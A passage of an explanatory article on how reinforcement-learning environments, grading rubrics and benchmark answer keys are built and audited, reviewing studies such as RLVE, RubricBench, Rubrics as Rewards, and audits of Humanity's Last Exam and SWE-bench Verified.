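Wang and colleagues also left out one check at a time, generated new training data and used it to train a small model. The model's average score on four tests was 22.3% before training and 31.9% after training on fully checked tasks. It was 22.6% without the requirement that graders agree, and 24.1% without the test on the untouched computer. The other three checks mattered less. This ranking is shaky because scores on individual tests moved in both directions and each version used different tasks. But bad graders plausibly do the most damage, since a model trained on attempts marked successful also learns from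 those a grader wrongly passed.

On a sample of 100 attempts, the grading programs agreed with the majority of model judges 95% of the time. One of the judges, GLM-5.2, had also written the programs. Two judges from other companies agreed with the programs 92% of the time, so a quirk of GLM-5.2 is unlikely to explain the high agreement. But no people took part in the comparison, so a mistake shared by all the models would go unnoticed.

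The other limit is that requiring a success rejects tasks that are too hard for the models along with broken ones, as SeRL's filter does. Hints reduce this loss; they raised the average success rate from 21.3% to 45.6%. An exhaustive search doesn't depend on a model's ability, but it is practical only when there are few enough possible actions to try them all.

### Why one team built 400 environments by hand

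In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) also tried to have leading models build environments, but gave up. The 400 environments they published in late 2025 were all built by hand. Each is simpler than a website and consists of an instruction with blanks, a program that generates endless problems to fill them, and a program that checks answers. The subjects include sorting, Sudoku, integration and programming puzzles.

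They give three reasons why the model-built environments fell short. Some instructions were ambiguous, as "sort this list" would be if it didn't specify ascending or descending order. The programs that generated problems didn't produce valid and varied ones reliably or efficiently enough. And the checking programs couldn't handle the variety of answers that models give, though a correct answer should pass even in an unexpected form.

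They add that models struggled to design problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. Sudoku is one such problem. The generator fills in a complete grid and blanks out some cells. The solver has to work out the missing numbers, while the checker only confirms that each row, column and box follows the rules. The checker doesn't need to solve the puzzle or store the original grid, so it will accept a different valid solution.

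Integration can work the same way. The generator picks a function, such as x² sin x, differentiates it to get 2x sin x + x² cos x, and asks the model for a function with that derivative. Differentiating is routine even when integrating isn't, as is often the case, so the environment can produce problems that it has no means of solving. The checker must be written carefully, because x² sin x + 5 is also correct, and a program that compared it with the original function character by character would reject it.

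This trick is valuable near the limit of a model's ability because the grader doesn't have to be as capable as the solver. Finding a problem that suits it requires knowing a field well enough to spot a process that is easy in one direction and hard in the other. Zeng and colleagues think this usually takes expert knowledge and deliberate engineering.

Their evidence about models is thin. They describe their attempts as preliminary and give no failure rates, and models have improved a lot since. But the later projects don't really contradict them, because those projects got usable environments by adding searches, audits, repeated attempts and human checks. The later projects also ran into similar faults: the reset that changed the apartment data is an example of an unreliable generator, and the scripts that couldn't read application files are examples of graders that couldn't handle varied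 output.

Running the software reveals some of the three faults more easily than others. A generator that crashes is easy to catch. Having many different models attempt the task can expose a checker that is too strict, but only if there is another way to tell that the rejected answers are correct. Ambiguity is harder to detect, because every model may interpret an instruction the same way even when a person in the field would have meant something different.

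### Working software and realistic work

A site works if it starts, resets to the same state every time and lets a user log in, regardless of what its builder claimed. An attempt that reaches the required end state shows that the task can be solved, but only if the end condition is correct. For example, a grader that checks whether an order was placed, but not what it contains, would count an order for the wrong items as proof that the task can be done.

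Li and colleagues distinguish an environment's correctness from its fidelity, which is how closely it matches the setting it imitates. A task can run flawlessly in a simulator whose behaviour or workflow differs from the real setting. They conclude that researchers have established methods for testing correctness, but methods for testing fidelity are still at an early stage.

The Gym-Anything environments show why it is difficult to automate checks of whether an environment is realistic. The selection started from data on which software contributes most to the US economy, but many of those programs require a paid licence or an online account, so the system substituted the closest free alternative where possible. Testing can show that the substitute runs, but someone who uses the original every day would have to judge whether the work is still the same. Similarly, the laboratory software OpenELIS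 behaves the same with real and invented patient records, and judging whether the invented ones are plausible takes some knowledge of laboratories.

How much this matters depends on the purpose. Zeng and colleagues did not design their puzzles to resemble real work, yet training on them raised a small model's average score on six tests of mathematics, coding and logic by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing the model's original training with over three times the computing power raised it by 0.49 points. An artificial environment can therefore be useful for training, but a test meant to predict how well a model will do an accountant's job has much less room for error.

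Running the software also can't show whether the score rewards the right thing. In one Gym-Anything task, a model had to run an analysis in Epi Info, a statistics program for epidemiologists. It mistyped a number, so the program displayed a wrong result, but the model wrote the mathematically correct answer in its report. A separate check for shortcuts reduced the score to zero because this answer had never appeared in Epi Info. That is fair if the task was meant to test whether the model can use the program, but harsh if the aim was to get the statistics right. The environment worked correctly in either case, so somebody has to decide what an epidemiologist would want from the task.

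## How rubrics are written, and how models' rubrics compare with experts'

For open-ended work, a rubric is where someone writes down what a professional would want from the answer. A grader decides, yes or no, whether the answer meets each of the weighted criteria, and the score is the points earned divided by the points available. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, write it as:

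score = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all positive weights)

Some rubrics also have criteria with negative weights, which take points off for things like dangerous advice. These weights count in the numerator of the score but not in the denominator, so a perfect answer still scores 1.

Suppose someone with a sore knee asks how much ibuprofen to take and mentions that they are on warfarin, a blood thinner. Taking the two together can cause dangerous bleeding. Answer A recommends a dose of ibuprofen and gives sensible advice about the knee, but does not mention the warfarin. Answer B warns against the combination but does not suggest rest and ice. The table shows how both answers score under a physician's rubric and under a model's draft rubric that is identical except that it leaves out the criterion for the warning.

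| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns against taking ibuprofen with warfarin | 5 | no | yes |
| Explains when to see a doctor about the knee | 2 | yes | yes |
| Suggests resting and icing the knee | 2 | yes | no |
| Uses plain language | 1 | yes | yes |
| **Score with the physician's rubric** | 10 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| **Score with the model's draft** | 5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

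This one omission reverses the ranking and gives the dangerous answer full marks. A reviewer could easily approve the draft because its three criteria are all sensible. If group relative policy optimization compared only these two answers, the omission would change A's advantage from −1 to +1, and training would make the dangerous answer more likely.

A scores 5/10 even on the physician's rubric. Adding a criterion worth −5 points for recommending ibuprofen would lower A's score to (5 − 5)/10 = 0.

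A grader can also misapply a good rubric. With the physician's rubric, a grader might credit A with a warning because A mentions side effects in general. This error needs a different remedy from choosing the wrong criteria, but a study that compares only a model's final scores with an expert's can't show which error occurred.

### How physicians write rubrics

Rubrics can take a lot of expert work. For HealthBench, a medical test from OpenAI, 262 physicians wrote rubrics for 5,000 conversations, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026). They produced 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. Because models generated most of the conversations, much of the physicians' knowledge went into the rubrics.

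Each criterion describes something specific to look for and has a positive or negative number of points. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) says that criteria cover things such as factual accuracy, following instructions and sending the patient for further care when necessary. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a conversation in which an emergency physician asks about a rise in cardiac arrests on her unit. An answer would fail one of the rubric's ten criteria if it wrongly claimed that vasopressin should replace epinephrine, an error that someone without medical training would have no reason to think of.

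HealthBench adds up the points, so several small successes can offset one serious failure. *ClinConsensus*, a Chinese test with 30 criteria per case, sets a minimum level of coverage instead.

Other medical projects have a model write the first draft, but they differ in what they ask of the physicians. For *MedDialogRubrics* (2026), three experts vote on whether to keep each criterion, which needs two votes to stay. They can also suggest changes to its wording or scope. For *MedRealMM* (2026), physicians point out missing criteria, wrong weights and other oversights. A model then revises the rubric, and the process repeats until the physicians have no more comments.

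In the knee example, experts voting line by line would keep all three of the model's criteria, and nothing in the vote would prompt them to think of the warning the model left out. Asking them what is missing is harder work, but it addresses the omission directly.

### Rubrics as a training signal

Reinforcement learning first worked well on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) extended it to medicine and science by using rubric scores as the reward. They couldn't get enough rubrics from experts, so they had models write them using a reference answer for each question. The medical set has about 20,000 questions with an average of 7.5 criteria each.

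One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg patient with severely acidic blood in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The rubric gives 5 points for applying the formula, 5 for recommending about 150 and 4 for explaining why the first dose should be only a partial correction. A model given only the question, without the reference answer, could easily have written a rubric that rewarded 780.

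During training, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 answers to each question. A model judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored them, and group relative policy optimization used the scores to update the small model. Gunjal and colleagues tried two ways of scoring. In one, the judge gave a verdict on each criterion and a program combined the verdicts, using weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. In the other, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single mark from 1 to 10. The single mark worked slightly better overall, but it is harder to trace to specific criteria.

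They then compared different rewards by training on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and testing on 1,000 others, using the physicians' rubrics for the test.

| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's mark, with no rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Judge's mark, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
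| Model's rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The same judge applied every rubric, so the last three rows test the choice of criteria. The rubrics that the model wrote with a reference answer trained the small model as well as the physicians' rubrics did. This could save experts' time, since writing one good answer is probably much quicker than writing eleven criteria. Experts are still needed, though, because Gunjal and colleagues treat the reference answers as a stand-in for expert guidance.

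The case for reference answers is also weaker than it looks from the table. In another comparison, a model trained with rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without reference answers scored 34.2%, almost the same as with the physicians' rubrics. This may be partly because a small model has a lot of basic medicine to learn, and any reasonable rubric will reward it for learning that. Rubrics that work well for teaching the basics may be much less useful for training a model that already gets them right.

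Removing the pitfall criteria made no difference to the results. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that models are bad at writing them because it takes experience to anticipate which mistakes will be common or serious.

### The gap on RubricBench

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between human and model rubrics directly in *RubricBench*. Their test has 1,147 pairs of answers, mostly from general chat, coding and science. They took the pairs from public datasets in which people had already picked the better answer, and kept those likely to mislead a judge. In many pairs, the worse answer is at least one and a half times as long as the better one, more neatly formatted or more confident in tone. Others have instructions with several requirements, some unstated, or reasoning with mistakes that the final answer hides.

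Two annotators independently wrote criteria for each instruction without seeing either answer, so they couldn't tailor the criteria to the answer they liked. A senior reviewer merged the two drafts and kept only what the annotators agreed on. Most of the finished rubrics have four to six yes-or-no criteria. The nine team members were practitioners and doctoral students in computer science or related fields. They knew the subjects in the test, but we can't tell from the results how much a specialist physician or lawyer would add.

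Zhou and colleagues then had seven models pick the better answer in each pair with no rubric, with a rubric the model had written itself, and with the human rubric. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric | Gap between rubrics (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% | 26.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% | 22.1 |
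| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% | 28.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% | 24.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% | 28.3 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% | 27.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% | 27.3 |

The gap ranges from 22 to 28 points and averages about 26, though the paper's headline figure is 27. The models' own rubrics helped every judge, but they helped most judges only a little.

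Using more computing power to write the rubrics didn't close the gap. GPT-4o-mini was right 48.0% of the time when it sampled four rubrics and 46.8% when it sampled 32, and having a model revise its rubric repeatedly made almost no difference. By contrast, Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with only two criteria chosen at random from each human rubric, and 85.3% with eight.

These numbers come from pairs chosen to fool judges, which is why some models did worse than chance without a rubric. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary work. *From Cases to Criteria* (2026) presents a newer method that generates rubrics using examples from past evaluations. Its rubrics were 21.8 points less accurate than human ones on RubricBench, but only 4.1 points less accurate on HealthBench. The 27-point gap is therefore evidence that models' rubrics fail when the worse answer looks good, which is when a grader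 is most useful, but it isn't a good estimate of how much worse those rubrics are in general.

### What models leave out

Zhou and colleagues also compared the generated criteria with the human ones. Five methods of generating rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, while 54% to 76% of the generated criteria matched nothing in the human rubric. The method that recovered the most starts from general criteria that people chose. The matching rule was strict, since a generated criterion counted as a match only if it would accept and reject essentially the same answers as a human one. A criterion with no match could still be useful, and *From Cases to Criteria* makes the same point about its own results.

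The examples are more informative than the percentages. In one, a user asks for Java code that converts database queries from SQL to MongoDB in "all the cases". Covering every case isn't realistic, so the human rubric requires the answer to say so and define which cases it covers. The model's rubric requires the code to handle all cases and use particular software libraries. It therefore passes code that falsely claims to be complete and fails an answer that is honest about its limited scope.

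Another user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years but doesn't give an interest rate. The human rubric gives credit for asking for the rate. The model's rubric checks the arithmetic, so a response that assumes 3% and calculates a figure passes, while one that asks for the rate fails because it has no number.

The worst results were on safety, where the right response is often to refuse. With one method, Gemini 3 Flash picked the right answer in only 25.3% of the safety pairs when it used its own rubrics, and in 91.3% when it used human ones. For a request for fetishistic content about a real person, the model's rubric required the answer to include the requested details. Unstated needs pose a milder version of the problem. The annotators' guidelines give the example of a walking tour for elderly people, which needs rest breaks and accessible routes even if nobody asks for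 them.

In each failed case, the model accepted the request as written and turned it into a checklist. Fixing these failures doesn't require a specialist, because a careful layperson would notice the missing interest rate. Such omissions may well become rarer as models improve, and telling the model to consider whether the task is possible might already prevent some of them.

Generated rubrics can also lack specialist knowledge. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) compared generated rubrics for financial research with experts' rubrics and found that most generators included the experts' criteria but left out the correct values. For example, a generated rubric might check whether an answer states a company's operating margin, while the expert's would also give the correct figure. Without that figure, the judge must supply it and could pass an answer that confidently states a wrong one.

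### Wrong criteria and wrong verdicts

In a smaller experiment on 100 of the pairs, Zhou and colleagues separated the effect of the rubric from that of the grader. With rubrics written by people, human graders chose the right answer 92% of the time and Gemini 83%. With rubrics written by Gemini, human graders fell to 61% and Gemini to 54%. Changing the rubric therefore lowered accuracy by about 30 points, while replacing the human graders with Gemini lowered it by only 7 to 9. This suggests that, on this test, choosing the wrong criteria lowered accuracy much more than misapplying them. With so few pairs, each figure could be off by up to about ten points, but that is far too little to explain the effect of the rubric.

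The judge still misapplied rubrics. In one case, the human rubric required complete replacement code. The judge noted that one answer failed to provide it, but chose that answer anyway because it explained the problem better. In another, both answers broke an essential requirement, and the judge picked the one that met more of the remaining criteria. Weighting the criteria might help, since those in RubricBench have no weights.

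Graders misapply criteria much more often in some subjects than in others. Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) tested this in *Learning to Judge* with a framework called GER-Eval. They had five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, write general criteria, such as "coherence" or "accuracy", for a type of task, each with a definition and a scale. The models then scored texts using their own criteria, each other's and people's.

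When the models all applied Llama's criteria to everyday dialogue, they agreed well, with an intraclass correlation between 0.73 and 0.81 (1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none). On summaries of biomedical papers, the correlation was between −0.02 and 0.19. For "accuracy" it was 0.07, so models given the same definition and the same summaries produced almost unrelated scores.

Comparing the models' scores with people's gives a similar result. When the models used criteria chosen by people, their scores had a correlation of 0.77 to 0.82 with human scores on dialogue, but only −0.09 to 0.30 on the biomedical summaries. Since the models hadn't chosen these criteria, the low figures reflect how they applied them. Siro and colleagues also conclude that models are worse at writing criteria for biomedical work, but their figures don't clearly support this, since the models' criteria corresponded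 to human ones at least as often for biomedical summaries as for news summaries. A model can apparently list accuracy as a criterion for a medical summary without being able to judge whether the summary is accurate. All five models date from 2024, and newer ones would presumably do better on the same summaries.

A model can also be consistent without being right. GPT-4o gave the same biomedical scores 92% of the time whether or not it saw worked examples first. This is a reason for caution about methods that use agreement as a sign of quality, such as the one that Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe in *CalibratedRubric*. Several model judges apply each criterion to a set of answers, and the system then calculates:

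(1 + number of answers on which all the judges agree) / (2 + number of answers judged)

At the strictest setting, the filter keeps a criterion only if the result is at least 0.80. A criterion on which the judges agree for 15 of 18 answers just passes, at 16/20. On legal tasks with human labels, the filter raised the judges' agreement with people from 0.604 to 0.743 on kappa, a scale that corrects for agreement by chance. It needs no expert labels, so it is a cheap way to reduce misapplication.

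The filter can't fix a bad choice of criteria because, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, it "cannot recover dimensions absent from the candidate pool". It might even make the choice worse. The strictest setting kept 286 of 624 criteria in one financial set and 81 of 195 in another, and the criteria that require the most judgement are probably the most likely to be removed. If the judges in the knee example disagreed about what counts as an adequate warning, the filter would delete the 5-point criterion and keep the one about plain language.

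Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, also study only whether judges apply given criteria correctly, in their case to the long outputs of agents. (How closely model judges agree with experts on finished work is a larger question.)

### Where models' rubrics come close

Some models' rubrics do nearly as well as experts'. In *Can LLMs Write Reliable Rubrics?*, Hong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied tasks in which a model must reproduce the experiments in a research paper. Each paper needs its own rubric, which takes experts a lot of effort to write. They tried four ways of generating these rubrics with two models, and measured how closely the results matched the original rubrics in meaning and in the scores they produced. With the best method, the match in scores approached the human baseline, although the criteria became only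 modestly more similar in meaning.

This evidence about choosing criteria is more encouraging than RubricBench's. Two rubrics can evidently use different criteria and still rank work similarly, so a low overlap with an expert's list isn't a serious fault on its own. The task probably helps too, because a research paper describes its own methods and results, which gives the model a source for its criteria, much as a reference answer does in *Rubrics as Rewards*. The user who asked about savings gave the model no such source.

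However, the generated rubrics were often too fine-grained, tended to give high scores and adapted less well to each paper's field. Splitting a task into many small criteria can inflate scores if most of the added criteria are easy, because the few that matter then make up a smaller share of the total. If someone split the three minor criteria in the knee example into fifteen worth one point each, Answer A would score 15/20, or 0.75, even though it ignores the warfarin.

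Similarly, in finance, *FinAutoRubric* uses expert guidance to generate rubrics, and these include the expert's values more often than other generators' rubrics do. Its rubrics produced scores that matched those from experts' rubrics about as closely as any other generator the paper tested, or more closely.

Rubricon, from the company Handshake AI, is meant to find missing criteria automatically. In one step, a model writes an answer meant to meet every criterion in the draft rubric. A separate reviewer model, given the task and this answer but not the rubric, lists what a good answer would still need. Relevant omissions become new criteria. In the knee example, the draft could lead to something like Answer A, and a reviewer with the relevant knowledge of warfarin would catch the problem. Omissions are easier to notice this way because the reviewer has a specific answer to criticize.

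In another step, a stronger and a weaker model answer the same question, and the system compares how often each meets a given criterion. If the stronger model meets it 40% of the time and the weaker one 60%, the difference is −0.20, and the criterion probably rewards the wrong thing. The system deletes any criterion with a difference below −0.10. Tkachenko and colleagues compared how their rubrics and experts' rubrics ranked answers, and found 9% better agreement than with the best rival method.

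Both steps depend on knowledge that some model already has. The reviewer can't point out an omission it doesn't recognise, and the comparison needs one model that is reliably better than the other at the task. If the strongest model can't do the task, its answers may be no better than the weaker model's, and the difference between them would then be mostly noise. The system can also take an expert's reference answer, notes or criticisms of particular answers as input. On the hardest tasks, this is probably the most efficient use of an expert's time, because the expert can supply the missing knowledge and let the models write the rest of the rubric.

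## How to tell a hard task from a broken one

A reference answer helps only if it is right. Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 very difficult academic questions, included a case of complete oculomotor palsy, in which a patient loses the use of a nerve that moves the eye. The official answer was that the damage was in the reticular formation. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) corrected this to the midbrain, which contains the nerve's nucleus. Under the original key, a model that answered "midbrain" in all 64 attempts would score zero, the same as a model that could not solve the problem.

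A pass rate of zero can mean the task is sound but too hard for the model. It can also mean the task is impossible, like placing an order on a website with no route to the cart. The instruction may be unclear, so the model sensibly answers a question the author didn't intend. Or the reference answer or tests may be wrong. The score is zero in every case, so someone has to look at the task.

### Why selecting for failure collects errors

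Developers who want hard tasks often keep the ones that a strong model fails. Suppose they start with 1,000 drafts, 50 of which have wrong answer keys, and the model fails all 50. The table shows what they keep, depending on how many of the 950 sound tasks the model solves.

| Sound tasks solved | Sound tasks failed | Wrong-key tasks failed | Tasks that look hard | Share of these that are broken |
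|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 525 | 10% |
| 90% | 95 | 50 | 145 | 34% |
| 98% | 19 | 50 | 69 | 72% |

In general, if b is the share of drafts with wrong keys and s is the share of sound tasks that the model solves:

broken share = b / (b + (1 − b)(1 − s))

The drafts are equally good in all three rows. A better model solves more of the sound tasks but still fails the broken ones, so as models improve, broken tasks make up a larger share of the tasks that look hard. Checking helps a lot, but it has to be very careful. If experts cut the number of wrong answer keys from 50 to 5, about 20% of the tasks in the last row would still be broken, even though 99.5% of the drafts were sound.

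Many tests are now near the bottom of this table. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the usual design for a reasoning test as obsolete, because models have become so good at tasks that are text-only, easy to grade, and doable by an expert in several hours.

The calculation assumes that the model fails every broken task. It may pass some by making the same mistake as whoever wrote the answer key. This is more likely if a similar model wrote the key. If the model in the last row passed 10 of the 50 broken tasks, the broken share of its failures would fall slightly, to 68%, and those 10 would go unnoticed among the tasks it passed.

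### Requiring an occasional success

One remedy is to drop any task the model never solves. Several people told Barber and Denain they want a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. This rule avoids spending money on tasks that may be impossible. Barber and Denain cite an estimate that training uses about $2,400 of computing per task.

This rule discards many sound tasks. If a model solves a sound task 2% of the time, it will fail all 64 attempts about 27% of the time (0.98^64 ≈ 0.27), and all 128 attempts about 8% of the time. If it solves the task 0.5% of the time, it will fail all 64 attempts 73% of the time. The rule is therefore most likely to discard the hardest sound tasks, which are the ones developers were looking for.

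Requiring at least one pass in 64 attempts can also let broken tasks through. If the answer key is wrong and the model gives the same wrong answer in 2% of its attempts, it has about a 73% chance of passing at least once in 64 attempts. For training, such a task is worse than one the model never passes. When one attempt in a group of eight matches the wrong key, group relative policy optimization gives that attempt an advantage of about +2.65, which trains the model to repeat the mistake.

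One of Barber and Denain's interviewees would include some tasks with a 0% pass rate alongside others at 5% and 30%, because the model may be able to learn from the 0% tasks later in training. That makes sense if those tasks are sound, but the model's attempts can't show whether they are.

### Blind solves

A founder of a startup that builds environments told Barber and Denain that a task with a 0% pass rate is acceptable if another annotator has done a "blind solve". This second expert gets the same instruction and environment as the model and does the task without seeing the answer key or the author's reasoning.

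If the two experts get the same answer, the task is possible, the instruction is clear to at least one specialist who didn't write it, and the key is probably right. If they disagree, they can compare their work to see whether one of them made a mistake or they understood the instruction differently. The second expert shouldn't see the key first, because it is much easier to follow a plausible argument to a wrong answer than to reach that answer independently.

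A match between two people's answers is stronger evidence when the answer is hard to guess. Another question that Zhai and colleagues corrected asks for the fewest read and write operations needed to combine two database tables. The original solution filtered the tables first, although the question ruled out storing filtered copies. The right answer is 465. Two people are very unlikely to both get 465 by accident, whereas on a yes-or-no question they would agree half the time by guessing at random.

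A blind solve takes about as much work as doing the task. If the second expert fails, that doesn't show the task is broken, because the expert may just know less about the subject. Two specialists with the same training can also share a misconception. Epoch AI's test FrontierMath: Open Problems uses problems that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve, so no one could do a blind solve.

### The errors in Humanity's Last Exam

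For *Humanity's Last Exam*, the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI invited contributors to write questions that leading models couldn't answer. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) counted about 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that stumped the models. Expert reviewers then assessed those questions, but the organisers didn't expect them to verify a solution if this would take more than five minutes, as it often would for questions at the edge of human knowledge.

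If 3% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong answers and all of these stumped the models, they would make up 2,100, or 16%, of the 13,000 questions sent to reviewers. The real rate is unknown, and most of the 13,000 never reached the final test, but the test could end up with many wrong answer keys even if contributors were careful. This made a quick review risky at this stage.

FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, audited part of Humanity's Last Exam in July 2025. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) explains that the company's agent Crow and independent experts checked the answers to 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions against published research. Peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% or so depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent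 of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse then released a smaller, vetted set of questions. A conflict with a published paper doesn't prove that an answer is wrong, because the paper may be mistaken or may describe different conditions, but a question with that much evidence against its answer key is still a poor way to measure a model.

The test's makers offered rewards for reporting errors and had students audit the questions. Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagreed with the official answers to 15.4% of questions overall and 18% of those in biology, chemistry and health. If one dissenting expert is enough to count a question as disputed, the 18% rises to 25%, much closer to FutureHouse's figure. Part of the gap between the two audits therefore comes from how strict their definitions of an error were.

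The makers later produced HLE-Diamond, a version with 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains that they cleaned and refined the original questions with input from research communities. The new set is split evenly between reasoning and knowledge, and 272 questions include images. Because the questions are different, a model's score on HLE-Diamond can't be compared directly with its score on the old test, and a higher score isn't necessarily a sign of progress. The methodology describes how the questions were revised but doesn't establish how many errors remain. That would take another audit, preferably one that includes questions that models answer correctly.

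### The unfair tests in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was checked much more carefully and still had problems. In each of its 500 tasks, a model must fix a reported issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The grader runs tests hidden from the model, taken from the fix that the project's own programmers made. OpenAI created the set in 2024 from 1,699 existing tasks. Three software engineers reviewed each task, and OpenAI removed those with unfair tests or vague descriptions.

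By early 2026, scores had risen only six points in six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks, the company audited the 138 tasks that o3, one of its older models, hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

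They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 audited tasks (59.4%). In 49 of them, the tests were too narrow and required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a working solution with a different function name fails immediately.

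In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for things that nobody had asked for. One of these tasks came from a fix for three bugs in a mathematics library. Its description covers only one of the bugs, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described bug and failed the tests. The last seven tasks had other faults.

The 59.4% fault rate applies only to tasks that o3 struggled with. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16% of the full set, and the audit didn't cover the other 362 tasks. Faults are probably rarer among those, since o3 could solve them reliably. Even so, faulty tasks could account for most of the best models' failures. A model that scores 80.9% fails about 95 tasks, and if it failed all 82 faulty ones, they would make up about 86% of its failures.

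Models can still solve some broken tasks if they saw them in training, which is almost as bad. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them requires a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that the real project had added this parameter in about version 4.1. All the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions, so they had evidently seen them in training.

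Pass-rate rules have another weakness, because a success may only show that the model remembers the answer. It would have been more informative to have an engineer solve the task without ever having seen the project's fix. That engineer would probably have written a good solution that failed the tests, and a task's author needs to know when that can happen.

OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the test. Three engineers had reviewed every one of these tasks, which casts doubt on whether approval by a few reviewers guarantees quality. It probably helped the later auditors that there were more of them and that they knew which tasks to suspect.

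### Using models to find the errors

Spotting either of the faulty coding tasks doesn't take deep expertise. Anyone who compares the tests with the description can see what is missing, and a model could probably do this too. Wrong answers to research-level questions are harder to find, but models have helped with that as well. FutureHouse used an agent to look for contradictory papers, and Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba used models' failures to decide where experts should look again.

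One audit covered all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Outside experts first judged each question's wording, answer and explanation separately. Several leading models then attempted the question eight times, and a model compared the results with the official answer. Consistent failure by strong models could trigger another expert review. The researchers did not treat agreement with the official answer as proof that it was correct, since models can be wrong together. In-house experts made the final decision.

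For questions that seemed repairable, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections. Models could suggest more, and in-house experts chose one or combined several. Most of the experts had a master's degree or a doctorate in a relevant field. In the end, 668 questions were sound as released, 1,143 needed repairs and 689 remained uncertain.

More than 27% of the original test was usable, because some repairs changed only the explanation, which doesn't affect scores. Zhai and colleagues therefore looked separately at text-only questions whose wording or answer had changed. The table shows the percentage that four of the models got right before and after the repairs.

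| Model | Repaired questions: before / after | Whole text-only test: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 14.4 / 52.5 | 33.4 / 43.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.0 / 50.2 | 39.0 / 46.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19.0 / 48.9 | 40.4 / 48.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.9 / 47.5 | 24.9 / 36.4 |

For most models, the gain on the whole test is about a quarter of the gain on the repaired questions, which suggests that about a quarter of the test had faulty wording or a faulty answer. That is much more than the 15.4% reported by the test's makers, though Zhai and colleagues may have repaired wording that other experts would have accepted. The errors lowered every model's score but didn't change the models' ranking on the whole test, so they matter much more for claims about how far models are from expert level than for claims about which model is better.

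The higher scores are weaker evidence that the new answers are right, because models helped with the repairs and some answers may have shifted towards the answers models tend to produce. The experts evidently didn't just adopt the models' answers, since even the best model still got nearly half of the repaired questions wrong. But having new experts solve a sample without seeing the answers would test the corrections better than any model's score.

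The models also stated somewhat less confidence when a question was unclear. After experts repaired questions with faulty wording, average confidence rose by 2 to 11 points, depending on the model. Wrong answers in the key showed up instead as a mismatch between confidence and accuracy. Before the repairs, GPT-5.2 had often been confident in answers that the key marked wrong. Its calibration error, which measures this mismatch, fell from 63 to 28 on the repaired questions as a group.

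This suggests a rough way to decide which failures an expert should check first. If a model gives the same answer with high confidence in almost every attempt, but the answer key differs, the key may be wrong. If the answers are scattered and confidence is low, the task may be unclear or just hard. In coding, a similar sign of a faulty task is many different solutions failing because of the same missing name. These patterns can save experts time, but a model with a firm misconception will also repeat the same wrong answer.

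When a model flags a task as possibly broken, deciding whether the model is right can take knowledge of the field. One disputed question is about speculative decoding, a technique in which a small, fast model proposes the next words and a larger one accepts or rejects them. The task is to say how often the second model should accept the first one's proposals if the two are identical. The original answer was less than 100% of the time, because graphics chips do the two models' calculations slightly differently and so produce slightly different numbers.

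Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to exactly 100%. The acceptance rule uses the ratio of the probabilities that the two models give to a word, which is 1 when the models are identical. An engineer who has watched the technique run on real hardware might defend the original answer. To settle the matter, someone who knows both the theory and the practice has to decide which of them the question is about.

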